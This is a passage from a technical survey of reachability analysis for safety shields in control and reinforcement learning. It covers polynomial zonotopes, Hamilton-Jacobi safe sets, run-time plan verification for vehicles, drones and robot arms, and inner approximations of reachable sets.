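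Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the gain with $\dot x = -x + x^2$, a starting set from −1 to 1 and a time step of 1. Without $W$, the formula gives $0.368x + 0.632x^2$, whose exact range is −0.054 to 1. A zonotope cannot record that both terms contain the same $x$, so it allows values from −0.368 to 1. The program still has to add $W$, which is not small for such a long step. For example, the state that starts at −1 is at −0.225 after one unit of time, which is below the formula's exact range.

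### Polynomial zonotopes

A program gains little from the quadratic terms if it encloses the result in a convex set at every step. Althoff therefore introduced *polynomial zonotopes*, which allow products and powers of the factors that scale the generators. Kochdumper and Althoff's *sparse* form defines such a set as

$$\left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{h}\left(\prod_{k=1}^{p}\alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\right) g_i + \sum_{j=1}^{q}\beta_j\, b_j \ :\ \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1, 1] \right\}$$

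The vectors $g_i$ and $b_j$ are the generators, and the whole number $E_{ki}$ is the power of $\alpha_k$ in term $i$. The factors $\alpha_k$ are *dependent*, because one factor may occur in several terms. Each $\beta_j$ is *independent* and occurs only once. If all the powers in a term are zero, its generator is a fixed offset. The parabola has the generator (1, 0) with power 1, the generator (0, 1) with power 2, and no independent factors.

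Althoff's original form reserves a generator for every product of factors up to a chosen degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, that is 30,045,015 generators. The sparse form stores only the terms that occur, and the user doesn't have to set a maximum degree.

The result is again a polynomial zonotope after each of these operations:

- To multiply the set by a matrix, the program multiplies the generators and leaves the powers alone.
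- For a Minkowski sum, it joins the two lists and gives the factors new labels, since the two sets are unrelated.
- *Exact addition* also joins the lists but keeps the labels. It applies when both sets depend on the same factors, as $0.368x$ and $0.632x^2$ do.
- For a quadratic map, it multiplies the generators in pairs and adds their powers. Multiplying the two coordinates of the parabola, for example, gives $\alpha^3$.
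- For the convex hull of two sets, it introduces one new factor that moves between them.

The last two are exact only if there are no independent factors. Otherwise the program computes an over-approximation, because treating every factor as dependent would take too long. Guards also remain difficult. One option is to enclose the set in an ordinary zonotope before intersecting it with the guard, but the enclosure loses the set's curvature.

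Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models on a box can describe the same sets. To convert a Taylor model into a polynomial zonotope, a program rescales its variables to run from −1 to 1, which makes them the dependent factors, and turns the error interval into independent generators along the axes. Althoff argues that separating dependent from independent factors makes the set easier to simplify. He also says that polynomial zonotopes have an advantage over Taylor models because they can handle inputs that vary arbitrarily over time.

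Polynomial zonotopes can also keep track of how each reachable state depends on the starting state. Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff use this dependence in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) to find the states reachable from part of the starting set. They insert the factor values for that part into the stored formula instead of repeating the whole analysis. Kochdumper and Althoff have since worked with others to apply polynomial zonotopes to neural network controllers and shields.

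### Longer steps, fewer splits

Althoff compared three methods on a nine-variable model of ageing in cells. The starting set was 20 times as wide in every variable as in an earlier study, and the time span was 0.01.

| Method | First split | Sets at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearisation, zonotopes | 0.00009 | 98 | 18,316 s |
| Quadratic terms, zonotopes | 0.0050 | 6 | 4,121 s |
| Quadratic terms, polynomial zonotopes | none | 1 | 1,180 s |

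Most of the saving comes from the quadratic terms, even with convex sets. Polynomial zonotopes then made splitting unnecessary. The comparison may understate the benefit, because one variable caused most of the linearisation error and the program split mainly along that variable. Bounding the third-order remainder with a slow interval library took 1,121 of the 1,180 seconds.

Kochdumper and Althoff compared the sparse form with ordinary zonotopes and with quadratic zonotopes, the degree-two version of Althoff's original form, on two systems. The first was the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a repeating cycle. Its starting rectangle was 0.34 by 0.12, more than three times the area Althoff had used in 2013. The second was an 11-variable model of a car's drivetrain, in which the engine torque had to be at least 59 newton metres from 1.5 seconds onward.

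| | Zonotopes | Quadratic zonotopes | Sparse polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, no splitting | 9.33 s | 13.38 s | 16.52 s |
| Drivetrain, splitting allowed | 221 s | 93 s | 15 s |

In the oscillator test, the sparse form took the longest, but only its sets stayed small enough to prove that the cycle is stable. A check based on either of the other two forms would have rejected a safe system. In the drivetrain test, all three forms could be used to prove that the torque requirement was met, but the two older ones required splitting the set.

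On a spacecraft docking problem with four variables, the sparse form took 10.1 seconds, compared with 11.8 for a zonotope program and 18.7 for Flow\*. These times come from different machines, so the small differences mean little. On a model of gene regulation, the sparse form's time rose about 20-fold, from 6 seconds with 12 variables to 122 seconds with 48.

### Growing formulas

The main drawback is that the formulas grow. Squaring a set with 10 terms can produce 55 different terms, and squaring the result can produce 1,540. The program therefore has to reduce the number of terms regularly. It encloses the smallest terms in an ordinary zonotope and then encloses that zonotope in a box, which replaces the terms' dependent factors with independent ones.

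If the program replaces $\alpha^2$ in the parabola with an independent factor between 0 and 1, the set becomes the original box, which contains the obstacle at (0, 0.8). In longer computations, such replacements usually enlarge the set less, because terms with high powers tend to have short generators.

Repeated shortening also makes more and more of the set depend on independent factors, which the quadratic map handles only approximately. When the independent factors' share passes a limit, Kochdumper and Althoff's program replaces them with a smaller number of new dependent factors. Each replacement enlarges the set a little, so doing it too often also makes the result worse. Kochdumper and Althoff recommend keeping at most 50 generators per variable and 50 dependent factors in total.

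### Testing whether a curved set meets an obstacle

A program can find how far a zonotope extends in a given direction by adding absolute values. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes*, proved that the same problem is NP-hard for polynomial zonotopes, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. The problem is NP-hard even if the unsafe set is a half-space and every term is a product of two factors.

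The usual method encloses the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope and checks whether that intersects the obstacle. If it doesn't, the action passes. Otherwise, the program looks for a point of the polynomial zonotope inside the obstacle. If it finds none, it splits the range of one factor in half and repeats the test on each part.

The first enclosure of the parabola is the box, which contains the obstacle at (0, 0.8). After one split, the right half lies in a strip between the lines $y = x - 0.25$ and $y = x$, and the left half lies in the mirror image of that strip. Neither strip contains the obstacle, so the check now accepts the action.

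But the strips also reach down to −0.25, below the box's lower bound of 0. Huang and colleagues use $\alpha^2$ to show that splitting can increase the over-approximation in this way. They also show that the enclosure can be arbitrarily bad. The polynomial $16\alpha^5 - 20\alpha^3 + 5\alpha$ stays between −1 and 1, but the program gives each power its own factor and obtains a range from −41 to 41.

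Huang and colleagues prove that the enclosures converge to the true set if the program keeps splitting every dependent factor in turn. Each full round reduces the error bound by at least a fixed proportion, which is a quarter if every term is a product of two factors. But a full round over $r$ factors produces $2^r$ pieces. One of their examples, from a linear system with uncertain parameters, has about 50 dependent factors, so a full round would produce about $10^{15}$ pieces. After more than an hour of splitting, the computed outline was still far from the true boundary.

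## Precomputed safe sets and checks made at run time, 2005 to 2026

A tight reachable set shows where an action leads, but a shield must also check whether the system can stay safe afterwards. A program can compute this in advance for every state and store the results in a table, or it can check only the current state while the system runs. Checking at run time takes far less computation, but it must finish before the system leaves that state.

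### Solving the game for every state

The standard way to compute such a table for a nonlinear system is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin published a widely used version in 2005. Like a shield on a finite abstraction, it treats safety as a game, but in continuous space and time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The controller steers away from the dangerous states, and the disturbance, which may react instantly to the controller's choices, pushes towards them. The guarantee has to cover the wind history that happens to be worst for the chosen control, even though real wind doesn't react to the controller.

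Let $g(x)$ be positive when the state $x$ is outside the dangerous set and zero or negative inside it. The distance to an obstacle is one such function. The *value* of a state over a time $T$ is

$$V(x) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \sup_{a}\ \min_{s \in [0,T]} g\big(\xi(s;\, x, a, \gamma[a])\big)$$

where $a$ is the history of control inputs and $\gamma$ is the disturbance's strategy for responding to it. $V(x)$ measures how close the system comes to danger if both sides play as well as they can. If it is positive, the controller can keep the system safe for the whole time.

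To find $V$, the program starts with $V = g$ and works backward in time. At each grid point, it changes $V$ at the rate

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{b}\ \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, a, b)$$

where $b$ is the disturbance, and it never lets $V$ rise above $g$.

Take a car at a distance $d$ from an obstacle, driving towards it at speed $v$, with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s². It needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so at 10 m/s it needs 10 metres. With $g = d$ and enough time to stop, the solution is

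$$V(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

The gradient is $(1, -v/5)$ and the state changes at the rate $(-v, a)$, so their dot product is $-v - av/5$. Full braking, $a = -5$, gives the largest value, 0. The table has therefore stopped changing, and the safe set is final.

A shield can leave the controller's actions unchanged while $V$ is clearly positive, and apply full braking when $V$ gets close to zero. The designer doesn't have to choose a backup manoeuvre, because the maximum covers every available control. The safe set can also have any shape, not just a box or a zonotope.

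### The cost of the grid

At 100 points per variable and 8 bytes per value, the grid needs 0.8 gigabytes for four variables ($10^8$ points) and 8 terabytes for six ($10^{12}$). The program must update every value at every time step. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five variables, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) gives the same figure. Newer algorithms have not removed the exponential growth with the number of variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents an algorithm for systems that switch between modes, and the computation it requires also grows with the square of the number of modes.

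If a robot may meet obstacles in new places, a table computed in advance also has to include their positions as state variables. Adding a second car with its own position and speed to the braking example would multiply the number of grid points by 10,000.

Chen and Tomlin showed how to reconstruct the exact solution for a system from separate smaller ones if its parts do not influence each other. Two parts with three variables each then need two grids of a million points instead of one with $10^{12}$. Bansal and colleagues report a later method that also works for certain systems whose parts share variables or controls, including a quadrotor model with ten variables. For other systems, a program can treat the missing variables as disturbances, but this makes the computed safe set smaller.

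DeepReach trains a neural network to approximate $V$ without a grid. The network may be wrong about some states, so a designer needs a separate guarantee before relying on its safe set.

### Cells and measurements in the braking example

Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s and a shield stores one answer for each cell of 1 metre by 1 m/s. The car's cell covers speeds from 10 to 11 m/s. At 11 m/s the car needs 12.1 metres to stop, so the shield can accept the cell only if the cell's nearest edge is at least 12.1 metres from the obstacle. The car may be up to a metre further back than that edge. Depending on where the cell borders fall, the shield may therefore block it from driving on at distances of up to 13.1 metres, which is 3.1 metres more than the 10 metres it needs to stop at its actual speed.

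Halving both cell widths cuts this to about 1.5 metres but quadruples the number of cells. The calculation uses the exact stopping distance for the worst corner of the cell. A safety game played on the cells would lose more distance because of spurious transitions. Hamilton-Jacobi programs usually interpolate between grid points, which loses less but is not sound without an error bound.

A run-time check starts from the measured state. If the sensors show 10 m/s with an error of up to 0.1 m/s, the check has to allow for 10.1 m/s, at which the car needs 10.2 metres to stop. An error of up to 0.1 metres in the distance brings the total to 10.3 metres. If both readings are right, the check refuses 0.3 metres too early. This isn't excess conservatism if the model includes the sensor errors, because the car might be faster and closer than the readings show. A table would need a similar allowance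 in addition to the one for its cells.

### Verifying each plan on the road

In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) notes that verifying a learned driving controller in advance would mean listing every possible traffic situation. Every update to the controller would also require a new proof. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) instead verify each plan while the car is driving.

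Every plan consists of an intended manoeuvre followed by a *failsafe manoeuvre*, a backup action sequence that ends in a state where the system can remain safely, which here means stopping the car in a safe place. For each hundredth of a second, the program computes the areas that the car and other road users might occupy. If the car's area never overlaps with the others and the car stays on the road, the program accepts the plan. Otherwise the car continues with the last accepted plan, and it carries out that plan's safe stop only if the program repeatedly fails to find a new safe plan. *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes a framework of this kind that works with existing motion planners.

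Althoff and Dolan's car model has seven variables, including speed, heading and the angle of the front wheels. A grid with 100 points per variable would have $10^{14}$ points. Their program instead follows a single reachable set along the plan, using zonotopes and conservative linearisation.

The program assumes that other drivers stay on the road, don't reverse, and don't exceed the speed limit by more than a set percentage. If the sensors detect a driver breaking one of these rules, the program drops that assumption for that driver, which enlarges the area the driver might occupy. Without such assumptions, very few actions would pass the safety check. Krasowski warns that a loose definition of safety can leave only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at an intersection.

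Althoff and Dolan tested the program on a Cadillac at a former steel production site in Pittsburgh. The car made a double lane change at 7.5 m/s around a simulated obstacle, with simulated traffic. Verifying the 7.5-second manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds on a laptop. The plan passed when an oncoming car started 110 to 120 metres away but failed when it started 85 to 95 metres away. In the second case, the Cadillac would have kept to its earlier plan of stopping behind the obstacle until the road was clear.

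A fixed margin around every planned path would be simpler, but it can rule out safe manoeuvres. A car can stray more than a metre from its path in a hard swerve and much less when it moves slowly, so a margin large enough for the swerve would stop the car from creeping through a narrow gap between parked vehicles. FaSTrack, a method that Bansal and colleagues describe, can have the same problem. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute in advance how far a vehicle can stray from the path of a fast, simple planner. The planner then only has to keep that distance from obstacles, which saves time, but a single distance must cover the vehicle's worst deviation.

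### Switching to a backup controller

The *Simplex architecture* pairs a complicated, unverifiable controller with a simpler, verified safety controller and a verified rule for switching between them. Earlier designers fixed the rule in advance, using either an optimisation method from control theory or an offline reachability computation. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) combined elements of both with a reachability computation at run time. In tests on an inverted pendulum with limited control force, the region in which the design could guarantee safety was 227 per cent larger than with the earlier approach, although the 2016 journal version describes it only as over twice as large. The later version also ran on small embedded processors.

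Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, uses simulation instead of reachable sets. The method assumes that the dynamics are known and have no disturbances, so one simulated trajectory shows exactly what will happen. Before each step, the program does the following:

1. It simulates one step of the learned controller's action.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates a backup controller for up to $N$ steps.
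3. It accepts the action if the backup reaches a set of states in which it can stay safe forever, without passing through an unsafe state on the way. Otherwise, the backup takes over for this step.

If the backup could recover the system before a step, it can also recover it afterwards, because the program has either just confirmed this or let the backup take its own next step. By induction, the system stays safe forever. The work per step grows only in proportion to $N$, since the program never examines the rest of the state space.

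Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of vertical. With the shield, every state was safe in runs of both 200 and 1,000 steps. Without it, the learned controller was also safe for 200 steps and the cart travelled farther, but in the 1,000-step runs almost none of the states visited were safe. Some of the actions that the shield replaced in the shorter runs may therefore have been leading towards a fall, so excess conservatism may not explain all of the lost distance.

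### How run-time checks lose safe actions

A poor backup makes a shield reject safe actions even if the simulation is exact. Bastani also tried a backup that could balance the pole but could not stop a moving cart. The shield kept the cart within the states where this backup worked, so the cart hardly moved. The states from which a given backup can recover are only an inner approximation of those from which some control can.

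Suppose the braking car could clear the obstacle by moving 2 metres sideways. With a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², this takes about 0.9 seconds. At 20 m/s the car covers 18 metres in that time, but it needs 40 metres to stop. If braking is the only failsafe manoeuvre, the check rejects driving on when the car is 30 metres from the obstacle, although it still has plenty of room to swerve. A Hamilton-Jacobi table would account for the swerve, but it would need at least four variables.

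The backup must also finish within the period the check covers. Braking from 10 m/s takes 2 seconds. If the check covers only 1.5 seconds of braking, it can't confirm that the car would stop from any speed above 7.5 m/s, so it would reject any higher speed even on an empty road.

Looking further ahead makes it harder to avoid moving obstacles, because their possible positions spread out. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, consider an obstacle that can move one cell per step on a grid. By the third step it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of each of their test grids. This caution comes from the model of how the obstacle moves, so a tighter computation would not reduce it.

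Jin and colleagues also show that a safe backup can leave a system stuck. In one test, new obstacles blocked the route an agent had learned. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop prevented a collision, but the agent never reached its goal. Their own shield simulates the next few steps, including its corrections, to choose among the safe actions. With a prediction horizon of zero, the agent went in a loop. With a horizon of one, it found a way round the obstacles, on a path about 6 per cent longer than the best one. A horizon of two cut this to about 5 per cent but increased the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

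Deadlines make safety checks reject more plans. Althoff's earlier linearisation method split a set when it grew too large. Althoff and Dolan's program instead stops and reports the plan as unsafe, because splitting would make the computing time unpredictable. Bastani suggests that a shield should likewise treat an action as unsafe if it runs out of time to check it. Both choices keep the check sound, but they can reject a safe plan just because the computer is too slow.

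Earlier run-time algorithms for Simplex systems become more precise the longer they run, but they have no guaranteed finishing time. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021) shows how a program could choose its precision according to the time left before the deadline. The shortest computing time Lübke and Schupp could guarantee on a microprocessor was about 33 milliseconds.

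Althoff and Dolan estimate that in an emergency, such as a child stepping into the street, a car needs the verification result within about 0.1 seconds. Their program was too slow for this, so they planned to verify a few typical evasive manoeuvres in advance and store the results. Precomputed sets that keep the action as a variable extend this idea.

The braking car also keeps moving while it computes the run-time check. If an obstacle appears suddenly and the check takes 0.28 seconds, the car travels 2.8 metres at 10 m/s, which is all the distance the check had gained over a table with one-metre cells.

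### Avoiding emergency stops

Failsafe manoeuvres can be a nuisance even when they are necessary, because the robot brakes abruptly and then needs time to start moving again. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways to make them less frequent.

Each action of their learning agent lasts several time steps. At each step, the shield verifies only the next step and a failsafe manoeuvre after it. Suppose the action in the braking example is to drive on at 10 m/s for one second. Verifying the whole action and the stop would require 20 metres of clear road. Verifying 0.1 seconds of driving and the stop requires only 11 metres, so a car 15 metres from the obstacle may begin the action. After half a second it has 10 metres left, and the shield makes it brake.

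Simple sets are enough for such short steps. Thumm and colleagues connect a point-shaped robot's positions at the start and end of a step with a straight line, then widen the line by $a\,\Delta t^2/8$, where $a$ is the greatest acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. For the braking car and steps of 0.1 seconds, this margin is about 6 millimetres.

In their main test, a six-joint robot arm worked next to a simulated person. The shield triggered a failsafe manoeuvre in 2.5 per cent of the agent's steps, and in up to 7.5 per cent early in training. A common remedy is to penalise the agent whenever the shield intervenes. When Thumm and colleagues tried this on a simulated mobile robot, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent prioritised avoiding the shield over everything else, and its performance dropped sharply.

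The paper's own methods verify the whole action in advance. If the action fails verification, one method tries random replacements until one passes, and the other aims for a nearby point that the robot can reach safely. On the arm, both reduced failsafe manoeuvres to about 0.25 per cent of steps. Random replacement did not reduce performance there, and aiming for a nearby point reduced it only slightly. On the mobile robot, random replacement often found no action that passed, and aiming for a nearby point worked better.

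This tenfold reduction makes the robot move more smoothly, but it does not mean that more safe actions are allowed. The reachable sets are the same, and the advance check is stricter than the shield because it requires 20 metres of clear road instead of 11. The advance check would replace the car's action at 15 metres even though the first half second is safe.

### A drone in a narrowing canyon

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone experiment in which changing the model let a safety check accept many more actions. A small quadrotor flew through a narrowing canyon in a laboratory, where air from its rotors bounced off the walls and pushed it around. A learning controller proposed actions, and the check computed their possible outcomes with zonotopes. It accepted an action if the drone would avoid the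 walls and could still return to its current state. Otherwise, a conventional controller took over.

One version of the check used fixed worst-case bounds on the disturbance. The other predicted the disturbance's mean and standard deviation from recent flight data, and allowed for three standard deviations on either side of the mean. The researchers made five flights with each version, divided the canyon into two-centimetre squares and averaged the results over the squares. The check accepted 25 per cent of actions with the fixed bounds and 63 per cent with the learned ones.

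Both versions used the same zonotope check, so the improvement comes from the disturbance bounds, apart from chance differences between flights. The zonotopes made it possible to repeat the analysis during flight. An earlier framework that Bansal and colleagues describe also updated its disturbance model from flight data, but it used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which is impractical for more than a few variables, and the drone model has six. The experiment did not compare the zonotopes with exact sets, so it does not show how many of the remaining refusals were due to over-approximation.

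If the refusals that the learned bounds removed were correct under the worst-case model, they were not excess conservatism either. The learned bounds replace that model with a less cautious one, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the disturbance follows a normal distribution, about 99.7 per cent of its values lie within three standard deviations, the range Althoff and Dolan used for some of their sensor errors. The drone's control system takes 50 steps per second. If the values at different steps are independent, the disturbance in any one direction will leave this range at least once in about one second out of eight. The drone will not necessarily crash when this happens, but the proof does not cover it.

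Hadjiloizou and colleagues also replace the drone's nonlinear dynamics with a linear approximation. They compensate by adjusting the limits on its controls and states, rather than by adding a bound on the error as conservative linearisation does. They exclude sudden disturbances, such as a person pushing the drone.

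## Inner approximations and two-sided bounds, 2014 to 2024

Even with the learned disturbance bounds, the safety check on the drone in the canyon refused 37 per cent of actions. Its outer sets cannot show how many of these refusals were necessary. An inner approximation contains only states the system can reach, so if one of those states is unsafe, the refusal was necessary.

### Three possible verdicts

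With both an outer and an inner set, the check of an action can end in three ways:

- If the outer set contains no unsafe state, the action is safe and the check accepts it.
- If the inner set contains an unsafe state, some allowed start and disturbance lead there. The refusal is correct under the model, and more precision would not change it.
- Otherwise the case is undecided, and the program can try again with tighter sets.

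AbsSynthe's two sets of losing cells sort the cells of a game in the same way.

The zonotope from the order-reduction example illustrates all three verdicts. Its five generators allow $x + y$ to reach 5.9. Boxing the three smallest generators gave an outer set that reaches 6.5. Dropping them instead fixes their factors at 0, which gives an inner set that reaches 5. If the safety limit is 7, the check accepts the action. If it is 4.5, the refusal is justified, because even the inner set exceeds the limit. If it is 6, the case is undecided until the program repeats the check with all five generators, which shows that the action is safe.

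The gap between the bounds also shows how conservative the check can be, even if nobody knows the exact set. In this example, the check can refuse a safe action only if the limit lies between 5 and 6.5.

The program can use an inner set to decide when to stop refining, and the designer can use it to identify which refusals might be avoidable. An inner set does not by itself make a shield more permissive, because a shield that runs out of time still has to refuse an undecided action.

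A single trajectory that ends in a collision also justifies a refusal. If a thousand simulated trajectories all avoid collision, the action may still be unsafe, because the sample may have missed a dangerous trajectory. An inner set covers infinitely many trajectories.

### Why shrinking an outer set is not enough

An outer set may include unreachable states as long as it includes every reachable one. To compute an inner set, a program has to prove that each point in the set can be reached from some initial state under some disturbance. Goubault and Putot (2017), in *Forward inner-approximated reachability of non-linear continuous systems*, call this notoriously difficult and much more intricate than computing outer sets.

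For the two cars, the position ranges of 20 to 30 metres and 0 to 10 metres are both exact. But the true set of position pairs is a line segment, so no box with nonzero width and height, however small, fits inside it.

Shrinking does work if the true set $R$ is convex and the program knows how far its outer set $\hat R$ can be from it. Suppose that no point of $\hat R$ is more than $\varepsilon$ away from $R$. Let $B_\varepsilon$ be the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the origin. The *Minkowski difference*

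$$\hat R \ominus B_\varepsilon = \{\, s : s + b \in \hat R \text{ for all } b \in B_\varepsilon \,\}$$

contains the points of $\hat R$ that have at least $\varepsilon$ of room on every side, and it lies within $R$. To see why, suppose one of its points were outside $R$. Because $R$ is convex, a flat surface would separate the point from $R$. Moving the point a distance $\varepsilon$ directly away from that surface would keep it in $\hat R$ but put it more than $\varepsilon$ from $R$, which contradicts the error bound.

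The argument fails for sets that are not convex. For example, the reachable set might be a large square with a slit 0.2 wide cut into it. Every point in the slit is within 0.1 of the set, so the full square is an outer set with an error of 0.1. Shrinking the square by 0.1 leaves most of the slit inside, although the system never reaches the slit.

### Refining until the question is settled

If its starting and input sets are convex, a linear system has a convex reachable set at each moment. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, use this kind of shrinking in a program that needs no manual tuning. The user supplies the system, a time limit and the safe and unsafe sets. The program then works as follows:

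1. It estimates a suitable error bound $\varepsilon$ from a few simulations.
2. It computes an outer set that is within $\varepsilon$ of the true set, and shrinks it to obtain an inner set.
3. If the outer set stays within every safe set and misses every unsafe set, the system is safe. If the inner set leaves a safe set or meets an unsafe set, the system is unsafe.
4. Otherwise, it reduces $\varepsilon$ to between 10 and 90 per cent of its previous value, depending on how close the sets were to a verdict, and returns to step 2.

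The program meets any error bound by taking shorter time steps. The permanent error from each step shrinks with the square of the step length, while the error allowed per step shrinks only in proportion to the length, so repeatedly halving the step eventually brings the total error within the bound. This works only because the underlying algorithm, like the 2006 algorithm with three separate sequences, does not propagate earlier errors through the dynamics.

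Subtracting a ball from a zonotope has no simple formula, so the program subtracts a larger shape that has only $2n$ corners in $n$ dimensions. This shape extends $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as the ball, so the outer set has to be $\sqrt{n}$ times as accurate, or ten times as accurate for a system with 100 variables.

On a small electrical circuit, reducing the error bound from 0.04 to 0.01 increased the computing time from 0.26 to 0.55 seconds. The program also reached the right verdict on all ten problems from a competition for verification tools, eight of them safe and two unsafe. These are five of the results, with the times of other programs that experts had tuned by hand:

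| Problem | Variables | Verdict | Rounds | Time | Other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital building | 48 | safe | 1 | 2.1 s | 0.012–3.3 s |
| Vibrating beam | 200 | safe | 2 | 144 s | 12–319 s |
| Heat flow | 1,000 | safe | 1 | 59 s | 9.3–160 s |
| Space station | 270 | safe | 2 | 75 s | 10–59 s |
| Space station, unsafe version | 270 | unsafe | 3 | 191 s | 10–48 s |

In the last row, the other programs had an easier task because they only had to report that they could not prove the system safe, rather than prove it unsafe.

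Wetzlinger and colleagues also checked a car's planned path through traffic, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors. The road boundary consisted of 460 polytopes, and six other vehicles added 170 unsafe sets that changed with time. The program proved the path safe in 64 seconds. The scenario lasts only about three seconds, so this version could not serve as a run-time check.

If the car's path had been unsafe, the program could not have proved it. The system's state includes the planned path, which has no uncertainty, so the reachable set is flat in the path's directions, like the line segment for the two cars. Shrinking a flat set by any amount leaves nothing. For such systems, Wetzlinger and colleagues recommend searching for a dangerous trajectory by simulation. The loop can also run forever if the true set touches the safety limit without crossing it, because the outer set then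 always crosses the limit and the inner set never reaches it.

### Running a nonlinear system backward

The reachable sets of nonlinear systems are often not convex, so showing that the system reaches a given state requires other methods. One is to run the system backward from that state. If it arrives in the starting set, the state is reachable.

Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám, in *Under-approximate Flowpipes for Non-linear Continuous Systems*, published in 2014, do this for many states at once. They compute a Taylor model of the backward motion, a polynomial $P$ with an error interval $I$, so that a system now in state $y$ must have started somewhere in $P(y) + I$. The inner set then consists of the states for which this whole range lies in the starting set $X_0$:

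$$\{\, y : P(y) + e \in X_0 \text{ for all } e \in I \,\}$$

Suppose a system halves its state over some period, and the starting set runs from −1 to 1. The backward motion doubles the state, so if its Taylor model has an error of up to 0.1, a state $y$ came from somewhere in $2y \pm 0.1$. This range lies within the starting set if $y$ is between −0.45 and 0.45, and it overlaps the starting set if $y$ is between −0.55 and 0.55. One Taylor model gives both an inner and an outer bound on the true reachable set, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

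The resulting inner set is defined by a list of polynomial inequalities and can be curved. Ren and colleagues note that confirming the set is valid requires a search over intervals, which takes a lot of computation.

### Interval bounds with "for all" and "there exists"

Goubault and Putot work forward in time instead. Their approach builds on a property of continuous functions, which take every value between any two values they reach. Let $f$ be a function on an interval with centre $c$ and radius $r$, and suppose that its slope keeps the same sign and has a size between $m$ and $M$. Then $f$ moves at least $mr$ and at most $Mr$ to either side of $f(c)$, so

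$$[f(c) - mr,\ f(c) + mr] \ \subseteq\ \text{range of } f\ \subseteq\ [f(c) - Mr,\ f(c) + Mr]$$

For the earlier example $x(10 - x)$ with $x$ between 3.9 and 4.1, the slope is between 1.8 and 2.2. The inner range is 23.82 to 24.18 and the outer range is 23.78 to 24.22. The true range is 23.79 to 24.19. If $x$ runs from 3 to 5, the slope falls to zero at one end, so the inner range shrinks to the single value 24. As with linearisation, the method works best on small sets.

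*Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* (Goubault and Putot, 2023) extends the approach to questions about what a controller can achieve. Suppose the final position is $3u + w$, where the control $u$ and the disturbance $w$ both lie between −1 and 1. If the controller knows $w$ before it chooses $u$, it can reach any target between −2 and 2, because for all $w$ there exists a $u$ that hits the target. If it has to choose $u$ first, it cannot guarantee hitting any target exactly, but it can guarantee getting within 1 of any target between −3 and 3. The method handles any such sequence of "for all" and "there exists".

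The two-car problem also arises when there are several coordinates. Goubault and Putot give the example of a simple vehicle that moves for half a second with a small uncertain push. A general algebra program ran out of time on the full problem but could solve each of the three coordinates separately. The inner and outer bounds for each coordinate agreed to within 0.00001. The three ranges still did not form a valid inner box, because reaching a value in one coordinate might require a different control from reaching a value in another.

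Their remedy is to use each variable to control only one coordinate, while the other coordinates have to allow for every value of it. Take the coordinates $x_1 + 0.2x_2$ and $x_2 + 0.2x_1$, with both variables between −1 and 1. Whatever $x_2$ is, some choice of $x_1$ brings the first coordinate to any target between −0.8 and 0.8. The same is true of the second coordinate with the variables swapped. The box from −0.8 to 0.8 in both coordinates is therefore a valid inner set, although each coordinate alone can reach 1.2. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) tightens such bounds by going beyond the first-order approximation.

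### Staying clear of the boundary

Another group of methods shrinks an outer set, but uses the boundary of the starting set to prove the result valid. If a system has no disturbances and its trajectories never meet or split, it carries the boundary of the starting set to the boundary of the reachable set. Any connected region that does not touch this moved boundary is either entirely inside the reachable set or entirely outside it, because a path from inside to outside would have to cross the boundary. The program therefore has to test only one point of the region. If running the system backward from that point leads to the starting set, the whole region is reachable.

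Kochdumper and Althoff, in *Computing Non-Convex Inner-Approximations of Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Continuous Systems* (2020), scale down an outer set until it meets a criterion of this kind. The result does not have to be convex, and computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. According to Ren and colleagues, however, the starting set has to be a box.

Ren and colleagues (2024) allow any zonotope as the starting set. At each time step, their program cuts the boundary of the current inner set into small zonotopes that do not overlap, and computes where each piece may go. It also computes an outer set for the whole current set, contracts it until it no longer overlaps any of the moved pieces, and then tests the centre by running the system backward. Cutting up only the boundary can save much work. For example, a square divided into 100 parts per side has 10,000 pieces,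 while its four edges have 400.

An earlier boundary method shrank the whole outer set proportionally, while Ren and colleagues' program adjusts one generator at a time. For example, if a square collides with boundary pieces only on its right, the program shortens the horizontal generator and moves the centre left, without reducing the height.

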